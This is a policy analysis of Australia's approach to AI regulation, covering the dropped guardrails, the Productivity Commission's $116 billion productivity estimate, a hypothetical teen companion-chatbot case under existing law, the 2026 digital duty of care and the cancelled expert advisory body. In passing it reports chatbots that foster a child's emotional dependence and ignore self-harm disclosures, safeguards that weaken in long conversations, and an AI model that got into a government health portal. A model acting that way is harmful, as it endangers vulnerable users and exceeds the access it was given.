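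The Commission published its interim report on 5 August 2025. *AI laws should be 'last resort'* (Williams, 2025) reported that the Commission advised the government to pause work on the guardrails and make AI-specific regulation a "last resort". It also advised the government to review existing laws for gaps first. According to Capital Brief, the advice was likely to inform part of the discussion at Chalmers's economic roundtable later that month. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December, did not include the guardrails.

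The Commission released its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, on 19 December (Dawson and Amir, 2026), too late to influence the plan. By then the Commission could simply welcome what the government had done.

The guardrails were dropped after Ayres became minister, but the shift may have begun earlier. Chalmers had ordered the Commission's inquiry five months before Ayres took over, and his terms of reference asked for reforms that would raise productivity, not how best to protect people from AI. With that brief, the Commission was always likely to be wary of a new law covering the whole economy. Nobody outside the government can say how much weight ministers gave to the Commission, to industry or to their own instincts.

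The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), treats AI-specific rules as a "last resort". It says the government should consider one only for a particular use of AI, and only if existing regulation cannot be adapted well enough and a technology-neutral law would be either unfeasible or too weak. The Commission's model for a technology-neutral law is the deepfake law that Walsh also cites, which applies whether or not AI produced the images.

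The Commission accepted that some products need their own rules. Imported cars, for example, must meet national design rules before anyone may drive them in Australia, because general laws would not do enough about dangerous defects. Walsh has also used cars as a model for AI regulation. He and the Commission therefore disagree less about whether some products need their own rules than about whether AI is already one of them.

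### Where the $116 billion came from

The best-known number in the debate is the Commission's estimate that AI could add $116 billion to Australia's economy over the next decade. The Commission started from the work of Daron Acemoglu, an American economist who expects modest gains from AI. He multiplies the share of economic activity that AI will change by the average improvement in that activity. This gives the gain in multifactor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital together.

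The Commission kept the method and raised two of Acemoglu's assumptions.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could do or assist | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain in multifactor productivity over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

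The 70 per cent is the average of two guesses. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve software that firms build for themselves, which would be cost-effective in 50 per cent of cases, and half would involve ready-made products such as ChatGPT, which would be cost-effective in 90 per cent. The 16.4 per cent comes from studies in which AI saved workers about a fifth of their time. Acemoglu counted only labour savings, but the Commission assumed that in half of cases AI would also let firms get more out of their offices and equipment.

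It then divided the 2.3 per cent by labour's 53 per cent share of national income to get a 4.3 per cent rise in labour productivity. Australia's GDP was about $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3 per cent of that is roughly $116 billion, or $4,400 a person. So the $116 billion is how much larger a single year's GDP would be by the end of the decade. The total for all ten years would be several times larger.

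Replacing the 70 per cent with Acemoglu's 23 per cent, and changing nothing else, would cut the $116 billion to about $38 billion. The Commission had good reasons to use a higher figure. Acemoglu's number came from a study of image-recognition software at 2022 prices, and most firms now buy AI rather than build it. The time savings also came mostly from early chatbots, so the estimate may well be too low. The Commission acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" and gave a figure of $26 billion for the lowest forecasts it had found.

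But the Commission estimated the gain from AI as a whole, without including regulation in the calculation. It did not compare Australia with and without the guardrails, and it said in an appendix that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms.

Some of the press reported something different. *AI Could Boost the Economy by Billions If Not Hindered by Laws* reported that the economy could gain the $116 billion if the government did not stifle AI with tough new laws. A reader could easily conclude that the guardrails would have cost that much. Williams reported the number correctly, as a possible gain from AI. The Productivity Commission made the mistake easier by putting the number under the heading "Regulating AI for growth" in its *Harnessing data and digital technology* media release for the interim report.

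Calculating the guardrails' cost from the $116 billion would require an estimate of how much AI use they would have prevented. If they had stopped one in ten of the uses that the Commission counted, the loss would have been about $12 billion a year by the end of the decade. If they had led people to trust and use AI more, as the industry department hoped, they would have produced a gain. The department evidently saw no conflict between the guardrails and economic gains from AI, because it proposed the guardrails in the same document in which it cited an industry estimate of $45 billion to $115 billion in gains from generative AI.

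### The case for dropping the guardrails

The guardrails could have been too expensive even though nobody had estimated their cost, and the Productivity Commission had several serious objections to them.

One objection was that the guardrails would duplicate existing rules. A company that makes AI software for diagnosing illness already has to satisfy the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medicines and devices regulator, and banks have their own extensive rules. The Commission complained that the proposal "ignored the role of existing regulation". That is unfair, since the department had suggested letting existing laws take precedence where they did the same job, although it had not yet worked out where they did.

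The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed a quick review of existing laws alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission answered that guardrails designed without the reviews could not show businesses how the various laws fitted together. This is a good reason to delay the guardrails until the reviews are finished, but not to abandon them, particularly as the Commission could name only three agencies that had completed theirs. If every agency must finish before anyone considers a general law, the timing of that law will depend on the slowest agency.

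The Commission's evidence on compliance costs came mainly from the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It cited research finding that after the law took effect, venture investment in European technology fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States and the number of new apps entering the market halved. In one survey, large firms reported spending more than US$3 million each to comply.

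These effects are large enough that anyone who wants an AI Act should take them seriously, but they are weak evidence of what the guardrails would have done. The European law covers almost every business that holds personal data, while the guardrails would have applied only to high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Most of the studies also measured the first few years, when firms were still adapting, as the Commission acknowledged. The Commission also noted that larger organisations already followed practices similar to the guardrails. If so, the guardrails would have cost those organisations less to adopt, but would also have changed less of what they did.

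The Commission estimated that Australia's Privacy Act costs large firms about $2 billion a year. It took the costs from an overseas survey and divided them by five, a factor it called somewhat arbitrary. It could have made an equally rough estimate for the guardrails, which would have been more useful to ministers than the $116 billion figure.

Businesses also complained of uncertainty. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, told the Commission that unfinished lawmaking had made firms "wait-and-see" about investment. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know when the guardrails would arrive and who would be liable. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but said a lack of clear rules was also risky.

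Most of these complaints are about not knowing what the law will be, and passing the law would also have resolved that uncertainty. Industry views were mixed in 2024. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation as long as it stayed flexible, and *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, from the payments industry body AusPayNet, gave general support. Dropping the guardrails gave businesses certainty only while they believed the government would not change its mind again, and it changed its mind in November 2026, at least for frontier AI companies.

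AI is also hard to define. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia told Scimex that a precise legal definition was almost impossible without "inadvertently capturing standard software engineering". The department's definition was broad enough to include a spam filter, but the guardrails would have applied to ordinary software only when people used it in high-risk ways, which is rarely the case for a spam filter.

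The guardrails' breadth matters more for general-purpose models. The Commission objected that the guardrails could apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but anyone worried about what chatbots do to vulnerable teenagers would want them to apply. The objection is much stronger for a small business that uses ChatGPT to draft its emails, and the government could have met it by putting these duties on the developer alone.

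The Commission's best argument was that the guardrails would regulate processes rather than outcomes. A software company could write the policies, run the tests and file the records, and still sell a recruitment program that ranks women lower. A law against discrimination prohibits the harm itself, and will still apply when recruiters use newer technology.

But a law about outcomes works only if somebody can prove the outcome. Researchers at the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society told the Commission that AI systems are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is extremely difficult. In the job example, the applicant would need the test results and records that the guardrails would have required. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney told Scimex that existing laws had already failed to protect industries such as the news media from digital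 platforms. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) argues, in response to the Commission's interim report, that delay could expose people and institutions to significant harm.

The objections justified narrowing the guardrails, exempting industries with equivalent rules and reducing the requirements for small firms, but not leaving developers of general-purpose models with no duties at all. The guardrails would have duplicated existing law least for those developers.

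### Whether regulating AI would win votes

Walsh also said that regulating AI would win votes. Saeri, Noetel and Graham questioned 1,141 Australian adults for their *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the industry department cited in its proposal. About nine in ten supported a new government body to regulate AI, and about eight in ten agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

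Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 1,000 Australians for their 47-country study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of the Australians, 77 per cent said regulation was necessary, and only 30 per cent thought current laws and safeguards were adequate.

Questions like these are easy to agree with because they do not mention any cost. "Regulation" could mean either an AI Act or a few amendments to consumer law, so ministers could claim the 77 per cent as support for their own plan. The 30 per cent would be harder to reconcile with that plan, which relies on those current laws. The support for a new regulator most closely matches what Walsh wants.

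Walsh is probably right that an AI law would be popular, but there is little evidence that it would have decided many votes in 2025. Neither AI survey shows that anyone would change their vote, and in the Australian Election Study's survey after the 2025 election, voters named the cost of living as the most important issue. Both AI surveys were finished before an OpenAI model got into the Medicare portal in June 2026, so voters may care more about AI by the next election.

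## How existing Australian law applies to AI, and where it falls short

With the guardrails gone, Australians harmed by AI systems have to rely on laws that parliament mostly wrote for other purposes. How well those laws work depends on the harm. A shopper misled by a chatbot about a refund has a fairly ordinary consumer complaint, but a child who comes to depend on a chatbot that plays her boyfriend has a much harder case. Walsh was worried about people like her. Parliament improved matters for her in November 2026 by passing a digital duty of care, which obliges online and AI companies to prevent foreseeable harm to their users but will not start before late 2027.

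### What Action 7 contains

Under Action 7 of the National AI Plan, existing regulators remain responsible for AI, such as the Therapeutic Goods Administration for diagnostic software and the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) for much of what children encounter online. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists eight lines of work under this action, which include rules already in force, reviews and intentions.

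| Line of work | Already in force in December 2025 | Review or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Nothing binding | Build expertise at home and with other countries |
| Consumer protection | The Australian Consumer Law | Consult the states on minor clarifications |
| Online harms | Industry codes, and a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | Consider restricting "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images, and tackling algorithmic bias |
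| Copyright | Existing copyright law, with no exception for training AI | Consult on possible changes |
| Healthcare | Existing health law | Review whether it suits AI |
| Medical device software | The Therapeutic Goods Administration's rules | Clarify and strengthen them after a review |
| Security | Security rules for federal agencies that adopt AI | Continue work on the most serious risks |
| Privacy | The Privacy Act 1988 | Modernise the Act |

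The "single dot point" in Bello y Villarino and Fraser's headline is about right as a measure of what the plan added. Every rule in the middle column existed before the plan, so Action 7 created no new legal duty. Nothing in the right-hand column had a deadline. For instance, the government would progress the changes to consumer law "when appropriate".

In Action 7, the department also left out the most important reform, the digital duty of care that the government had promised in November 2024. Perhaps it did so because the communications minister was in charge of that reform. Anyone who relied on Action 7 alone would have underestimated what the government intended to do.

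### A 15-year-old and a companion chatbot

Suppose that in 2026 a 15-year-old girl in Sydney downloads a companion app from a small American company and ticks a box to say she is 18. For several months the chatbot plays her boyfriend and agrees that her friends don't understand her. When she tells it that she has started cutting herself, it keeps chatting and never mentions a crisis line. She stops seeing her friends, becomes severely depressed and ends up in hospital, and her parents find the conversations on her phone.

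Five areas of law might help. In any lawsuit an adult, usually a parent, would have to act for her.

| Law | Who can act, and against whom | Before or after the harm | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | The girl or the consumer regulator, against the app company | Mostly after | For compensation, that the app was unsafe or the company lacked due care, and that this injured her |
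| Negligence | The girl, against the app company and perhaps the developer of the model behind it | After | A duty of care, carelessness, and a psychiatric illness that the carelessness caused |
| Privacy law | The girl or the privacy regulator, against the app company | Mostly after | That the company mishandled her personal information |
| Online safety codes | eSafety, against the app company | Before or after | That the company lacked the required age checks or safeguards |
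| Under-16 age limit | eSafety, against social media platforms | Before or after | That a platform failed to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts |

Under consumer law, companies guarantee that their goods are safe and that they provide their services with due care and skill. *The National AI Plan & Children's rights* (Farthing, 2026) reports a discussion among 16 experts on how this applies to children who use AI. The guarantee would cover a child even if somebody else had bought the app. The company could not easily excuse itself by saying it never meant children to use the app, since suppliers are supposed to allow for unexpected users.

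The girl's legal options and ministers' powers depend on whether the chatbot is a product or a service. Farthing says AI usually counts as a service, but the consumer law lists software among goods. If the app is a product, the girl can sue its manufacturer over a safety defect without proving carelessness, and ministers can ban it or set a safety standard before it hurts anybody. If it is a service, she has to prove a lack of care, and ministers have no comparable power. She could also argue that the company misled her about the app's safety. That might help the regulator win a penalty, but the law generally bars damages for personal injury in such claims.

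In a 2025 review, the Treasury found that Australians have the same strong protections for AI as for other goods and services. This is true in the sense that nobody has exempted AI, but a family seeking legal help may find that their lawyer can't tell them which set of protections applies.

Negligence is the most natural claim but probably the hardest to win. The girl must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take precautions a reasonable company would have taken against a foreseeable risk, and that this failure caused her illness. Each reported case makes foreseeability easier to prove. Farthing mentions one from 2024, in which a 14-year-old took his own life after a companion chatbot encouraged him. His family later settled with Character.AI.

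New South Wales sets further conditions for psychiatric harm. Loneliness and dependence don't count unless they amount to a recognised illness. The court must also ask whether the company should have foreseen that a person of "normal fortitude" might become ill. This test seems to disadvantage a vulnerable teenager, but the court can take into account what the company knew about her. If its chatbot had stored her remarks about cutting herself, those records might help her case.

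She also has to prove causation, which means persuading the court that she would probably have stayed well, or at least better, if the company had taken care. The company will point to any troubles she had before, as OpenAI did with Adam Raine. The loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, and even a win may be worth little if the company has no assets in Australia.

Privacy law covers what the company does with her messages but gives her almost no protection from what the chatbot writes back. If the company passed her messages about self-harm to advertisers, for example, she could complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order compensation. Since June 2025 she could also sue for a serious invasion of privacy, if she proved that the invasion was intentional or reckless. The Privacy Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less, which might include a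 small app company, but the exemption is no defence to that lawsuit. The Information Commissioner's office has been developing a Children's Online Privacy Code, which it expects to finish by 10 December 2026.

### The chatbot codes and the age limit

The codes under the Online Safety Act fit the girl's case best. Industry associations drafted them, and they became binding when eSafety registered them. eSafety had sent part of the draft back in June 2025, and the measures for companion chatbots were one of its main concerns. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* gives 9 March 2026 as the start date for the codes that cover AI chatbots. Walsh spoke twelve days before those codes took effect.

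A company whose companion chatbot can produce sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must now either confirm that users are at least 18 before they can access that material or stop the chatbot from producing it. Having users click a button to say they are adults is no longer enough. The company must also provide crisis and mental health information.

In the example, the company took the girl's word for her age and gave her no crisis information, so it has probably broken the code. eSafety could act without proving that this had hurt anyone. According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), a company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to $49.5 million. But eSafety pursues systemic failures and does not resolve individual disputes, so its action might protect other children without getting the girl any compensation.

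The codes also leave out much of what happened to her. They cover pornography, extreme violence, and content that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. A chatbot can tell a lonely child that it loves her and that her friends are no good without producing any of these. The makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT may rely on safeguards instead of age checks. Those safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a regulator would have to test long ones.

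eSafety has had some success all the same. In October 2025 it demanded answers from four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had meaningful age checks, as eSafety later reported, and three did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Two had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. After the demands, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed chat for under-18s, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai put its chat behind a subscription, and Nomi promised to do more about age checks.

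eSafety was only partly responsible for these changes. American families had already sued Character.AI, which announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors everywhere. A subscription is also a poor age check. Still, a regulator using existing powers got three small foreign companies to change or leave within months, which is evidence for the government's approach.

Most children use chatbots other than companions, though. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79 per cent had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8 per cent, or about 200,000 children by eSafety's estimate, had used a companion. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, said the line between assistants and companions was starting to blur.

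The social media age limit, which Walsh praised, would not have helped the girl on a companion app. Fraser and Griffiths (2024), in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, explain that certain platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The limit took effect in December 2025, but it applies to services where people interact with one another, and on a companion app she talks only to a machine. It might have kept her away from a chatbot built into a social media platform, since she should not have had an account there.

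The laws that could compensate her mostly apply after the harm and require her to prove what caused it. A single regulator administers the laws that apply earlier, and these cover only certain kinds of material or account. They did not cover a chatbot that slowly replaces a child's friends.

### Why responsibility is hard to attribute

Bello y Villarino and Fraser's main legal criticism is that existing law makes it very hard to hold anyone responsible for what AI systems do, because the systems are complex, operate partly on their own, and often behave in ways that are difficult to explain.

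In the girl's case, a small app company probably rents its model from a large developer and adds instructions telling the chatbot to be affectionate. The girl's own messages also shape what it writes. If the chatbot encouraged her to drop her friends, the cause might have been the developer's training, the app company's instructions or months of conversation, and each company could blame the other.

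An AI case is easier than most injury cases in one respect, because there is a word-for-word record of what the chatbot told her. But she needs test results and internal documents to show that a safer design was available or that the company knew about the danger. The guardrails would have made companies keep much of this evidence. Farthing's experts saw secrecy about the technology as a barrier to proving cause, and suggested giving regulators stronger investigative powers and researchers access to data.

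Bello y Villarino and Fraser add that Australian courts have had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, consumer law, discrimination law or administrative law. This shortage tends to persist because, without precedents, a lawyer can't tell the girl's parents what their chances are, and the risk of paying the company's legal costs discourages them from suing. The lack of cases weakens the government's claim that existing laws "can apply" to AI, which remains a prediction for this kind of harm. It doesn't prove that the law would fail the girl, since companion chatbots are new and many disputes settle.

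They also criticise how governments use AI themselves. They count at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory state and federal policies on this, and complain that agencies have been poor at telling the public what they do with AI. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes the research on the second point. Since February 2025, federal agencies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI. Researchers at the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society could find no statement for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy, although the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of them exempt. Many of the statements they found were hard to locate, and some omitted required information.

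An agency's failure to publish a web page is weak evidence about how eSafety or the consumer regulator would handle a chatbot company, since the agency may still regulate an industry well. It is stronger evidence about how well rules work when they carry no penalty. The researchers recommended that the Digital Transformation Agency consider what consequences agencies should face for ignoring the policy. In the National AI Plan, the industry department relies on voluntary guidance to get businesses to test AI and explain their use of it. Companies are unlikely to do better with voluntary guidance, given that the government's own agencies comply patchily with a mandatory policy.

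### Whether it makes sense to wait

Bello y Villarino and Fraser explain the government's difficulty using the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge, an English scholar of technology, described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

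Farthing points to social media, where Australia acted late and ended up removing children under 16 altogether. She argues that this won't be possible with AI, because AI is becoming part of schools, healthcare and work.

An early rule can easily target the wrong harm, so the dilemma doesn't justify regulating everything early. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and that reveal mistakes quickly. Duties to test a system, keep records and report incidents fit that advice well, because a government can repeal them easily and they meanwhile produce the evidence it lacked at the start. A ban on companion chatbots fits it less well, since it would remove the product before anyone had learned much about who benefits from it.

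Waiting is therefore sensible only if someone is gathering the evidence that would end the wait. Regulators are supposed to do this, but AI companies have no general duty to report problems to them, so a regulator may first hear of one from a grieving family or a journalist.

Andrew Charlton argued the government's case in *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech in Sydney. He said that ministers were pursuing AI safety through every relevant agency, with new powers where needed, and called the result "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors".

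The codes are evidence for his view. Eighteen months after the government proposed the guardrails, it had dropped them, while the chatbot codes were in force under a 2021 Act. eSafety also already knew a good deal about how children get around age checks, which a new AI regulator would have had to learn.

But existing regulators can act quickly only where parliament has already given them the power. eSafety could demand rules on pornography and self-harm material because the 2021 Act covers them. It had no such power over emotional dependence, and parliament had to pass another Act to close that gap. The duty of care will start about three years after the government promised it. A general AI law could also still draw on existing regulators' knowledge of their sectors, since under one of the department's 2024 options they would have enforced the guardrails themselves.

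In the same speech, Charlton made an argument close to Collingridge's. He said that by the time the evidence of frontier risks is undeniable, the chance to get ahead of them may have gone. He treated the safety of children who use chatbots differently, as familiar work for regulators. But the evidence on chatbots and teenagers is also incomplete, and millions of people have already built habits around the products, so his reasoning about frontier risks applies about as well to chatbots.

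### The reforms of 2026

According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the government's statutory review found that the online safety framework, one of the laws in Action 7, had not kept pace with rapid change.

In July 2026 six ministers announced five priorities for AI safety. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promised to legislate the digital duty of care, and parliament has since passed it. The other four were promises of further work:

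- **Privacy:** consult on a second round of changes to the Privacy Act.
- **Workplaces:** pursue AI safety in a forum of government, employers and unions.
- **Consumer law:** examine options on risks such as shops setting prices by surveillance of their customers, and AI agents that make purchases.
- **Government decisions:** develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

The consumer law item might have been a chance to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but the ministers did not mention it. A month later parliament appointed a joint committee on AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the committee's task included reviewing whether existing laws were adequate, and that its report was due on 30 November.

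Anika Wells, the communications minister, released a draft of the duty of care bill on 8 September, and the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the opposition Coalition opposed the bill, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. In exchange, it gave users a right to sue and raised the penalties. The bill passed on 25 November. Companies that breach the duty will face fines of about $109 million or up to 5 per cent of global revenue.

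The law covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. Companies must take appropriate action to keep users safe from seriously harmful material and conduct, and must address risks in the design of their products. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, adds that companies must write a risk assessment every year and give under-18s stronger protection from material about suicide and eating disorders.

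An amendment by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, deals with companion chatbots directly. It applies only when a chatbot both simulates intimacy and fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). This is narrower than Stan's description of the law, which is that it will bar chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. The amendment also does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. It therefore targets the behaviour that harmed the girl in the example, but does not cover a chatbot that helps her with homework or listens to her after a bad day.

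If the same thing happened to another girl after the law took effect, she would have a much better claim. According to *Australia chatbot liability* (Called It, 2026), which relays the news site CryptoSlate's reading of the bill, she would have to show that the company breached its duty and that the breach contributed substantially to her harm. One harmful conversation would not be enough to prove a breach. A court could award damages (including for emotional distress), order the company to change its behaviour, or make it apologise. She could sue until she turned 21 or for six years after the harm, whichever was later.

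Compared with negligence, that removes the argument over whether the company owed her a duty of care, and she may no longer need to have a recognised psychiatric illness. It also makes causation easier to prove. She would still need evidence about the company's safeguards, but the annual risk assessments might supply some of it. A company that had recorded the danger of dependence and done nothing would find it very hard to defend itself in court. Company lawyers will know this, so some assessments will no doubt be vague.

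Tina Popa of RMIT University expects the right to sue to change companies' behaviour. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes a university media release in which she said that fines may not always be enough to influence the largest technology companies, but a class action by thousands of users might be. The threat is weaker for the small company in the example because it could leave Australia, as Chub AI did, though leaving would at least protect Australian children from it.

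Critics disagree about whether the law goes too far or not far enough. In Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), the Coalition's Sarah Henderson complains that it relies on "undefined concepts of harm" and threatens free expression. A University of Technology Sydney analysis of the September draft (UTS, 2026) found its idea of a safe online environment too narrow and unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. Both criticisms have some merit. "Appropriate action" is vague, though no vaguer than the "reasonable care" that courts have applied in negligence cases for generations. The duty will also do little about misinformation, which is another of Walsh's fears.

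The timing is a bigger weakness for the children he spoke about. The duty and the right to sue start 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an Act. A girl who is 15 today will be at least 16 by then, and only the older laws will cover her in the meantime. The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), ends the industry codes on the day the duty begins. The codes set fairly exact rules for chatbot companies on age checks and crisis support. The new duty is broader but less exact, so unless eSafety publishes clear guidance before the changeover, companies may have more freedom on those two points than they do now.

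The government can fairly say that it kept the promise in Action 7, because it found a gap and filled it. But the new law makes companies look for harm in advance and lets a regulator punish them if they don't, which is much closer to what Walsh wanted than to the plan he criticised. The law covers only online safety, so it doesn't help a job applicant whom a biased program ranks last.

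## The expert advisory body: how it was planned and cancelled

A government that relies on existing law needs people to tell it where that law fails. In 2024 the Labor government planned to get some of that advice from the AI Advisory Body, a permanent panel of outside experts. It cancelled the body in August 2025, after 15 months and before appointing anyone. Walsh concluded that ministers no longer wanted to hear from outsiders. That is a bit too strong, because they kept consulting outsiders on subjects and at times they chose. But their reasons for the cancellation were poor, and they told almost nobody about it.

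### From the temporary group to the permanent body

Husic promised an advisory body in January 2024, as Reuters' *Australia to create advisory body to tackle risks of AI* reported. The next month he named the temporary expert group, whose terms of reference also described its successor. The Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes the government's intention to create a permanent body that would give "regulators and policymakers" continuing access to technical and regulatory expertise.

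The temporary group also had to consider which uses of AI should count as high-risk, according to Gradient Institute's *Govt appoints AI expert group*. Most of its members were academics or lawyers, such as Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute, and Kimberlee Weatherall of the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nobody from a large technology company, business association or union. The permanent body was supposed to be broader. It would have drawn independent advice on AI's opportunities and risks from civil society, industry and academia, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

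The temporary group was due to finish in June 2024 but seems to have lasted longer. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, attached to a committee's report on AI, the independent senator says the group's term ended in September (Pocock, 2024). The government proposed the guardrails that same month. When ministers reconsidered the guardrails in 2025, the experts who had advised on them no longer had an official role in the discussion.

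The May 2024 budget included money for the permanent body. Press reports often give its cost as $21.6 million, but that sum also covered the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to use AI and which the government was moving to the industry department from CSIRO, the national science agency. The budget did not divide the sum between the two, so the body's share is unclear. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) spread the $21.6 million over five years, while iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported four years. The department received another $8.5 million over two years to lead the government's work on safe and responsible AI, so even under Husic a good part of the money for AI safety went to civil servants.

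### Fifteen months of choosing members

About 275 people applied to join the body. By February 2025 the department had a shortlist of 12 people, and Husic asked them for the documents needed to appoint them. According to Information Age, they then heard nothing for six months.

The May election explains some of the silence, because Australian governments by convention avoid major appointments during a campaign. Husic then lost his job to Ayres, who could reasonably have wanted to review his predecessor's choices. But the campaign lasted only about five weeks, and Ayres had been minister for nearly three months when the nominees got an answer.

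Western Australia's government was planning its own AI advisory board at about the same time. The version history in the Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* (2024) lists a draft for the state cabinet in October 2024 and a version ready for the appointment of members in December. The comparison is rough because drafting terms of reference is easier than vetting 275 people.

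The federal department spent $188,337 on the selection, including advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent probity advice. That is about $685 per applicant and less than 1 per cent of the $21.6 million. The lost time was more serious, because the government had neither the temporary group nor the permanent one from September 2024 until the cancellation, and it moved away from the guardrails during those 11 months.

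### What the released documents show

The Australian Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) records that on 3 February 2026 the Senate ordered the industry minister to hand over documents about the body by 5 pm on 25 February. Walsh gave his speech on the day of the deadline. Evans (2026) had reported on the documents for the ABC the day before, in *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts*. The cancellation had been public since December, so the new information when Walsh spoke was how the government had handled it.

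The Productivity Commission published its advice to pause the guardrails on 5 August 2025. On 6 August an adviser to Ayres sent over a brief on the body, and the next day the adviser emailed the department to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". Because these dates are so close, Ayres had probably decided on the body's future before the Commission's report came out, although ministers may have known in advance what it would say.

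The department wanted to tell all the applicants. Ayres's office agreed to tell the 12 nominees but not the other 264 or so applicants, whose questions officials could answer on "a case-by-case basis". The email to the nominees said the decision was no reflection on any of them.

Officials also received lines to use if anyone questioned the decision. If asked why the body was not going ahead, they were to cite the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and the need to rethink how the government got expert advice. They could add that the government was already hearing from experts through the economic reform roundtable and submissions to the Productivity Commission. If pressed on why the decision had taken 15 months, they were to say that the search for candidates had been rigorous and comprehensive. They could also say that lessons from the search would help the department plan future consultations.

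Every minister's office prepares lines like these, so their content is more revealing than their existence. The roundtable had not yet taken place, and it was about the whole economy. People who wrote to the Commission were responding to an inquiry into productivity. Neither the roundtable nor the inquiry would give the government an expert it could consult again a month later. A rigorous search explains why finding 12 people took so long, but not why the government then decided against appointing them.

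The public learned of the cancellation four months later, and only because Jane Hume, a Liberal senator, asked about the body in written questions. The department replied that appointments to it "will not proceed" and that it would instead rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations" and the new AI Safety Institute. The National AI Plan, released days before the answer became public, had not mentioned the body.

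According to Information Age, officials were arranging to tell the nominees about the cancellation in August 2025. Ministers announced the institute on 25 November and the plan a week later. The lines from August that Evans and Information Age quote do not mention an institute. Reports often say, mistakenly, that the government swapped the body for the institute at the end of 2025. Information Age itself says that the government abandoned the body "late last year", which conflicts with its own account of August.

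In November the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was still working out how to set up the institute. In a ministerial briefing released under freedom of information law, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials asked ministers to note their approach by 8 December. Ministers may have had an institute in mind in August, but they went more than three months after cancelling the advisory body without announcing another source of advice.

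The other mistake is Evans's description of Walsh as a member of the scrapped body, which never had any members. He had belonged to the temporary group, as the ABC (2025) noted when its radio service interviewed him about the cancellation in December.

### The government's reasons

By December the government had a better explanation than the one it had prepared in August. A spokesperson for Ayres said that a "more dynamic" approach had superseded the body. This explanation has some merit, because full-time staff can test a new model in the week it comes out, which a panel of professors who meet every month or two can't do. Charlton also said that the institute would be able to "tap into" the knowledge of foreign counterparts, technology experts, unions and business.

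The institute can consult outside experts, but it decides whom to ask and when. Startup Daily points out that, unlike the cancelled advisory body, the institute gives these experts no formal, permanent role. The government could have had both, with the institute testing models and the advisory body advising ministers on the results and the policy.

Charlton's case for making every existing agency responsible for AI counts against a new regulator, but not against a panel of advisers. The AI Advisory Body would have had no authority over anyone and was meant to help regulators and policymakers throughout the government. If dozens of agencies each have to understand AI, they need shared experts more than a single specialised agency would.

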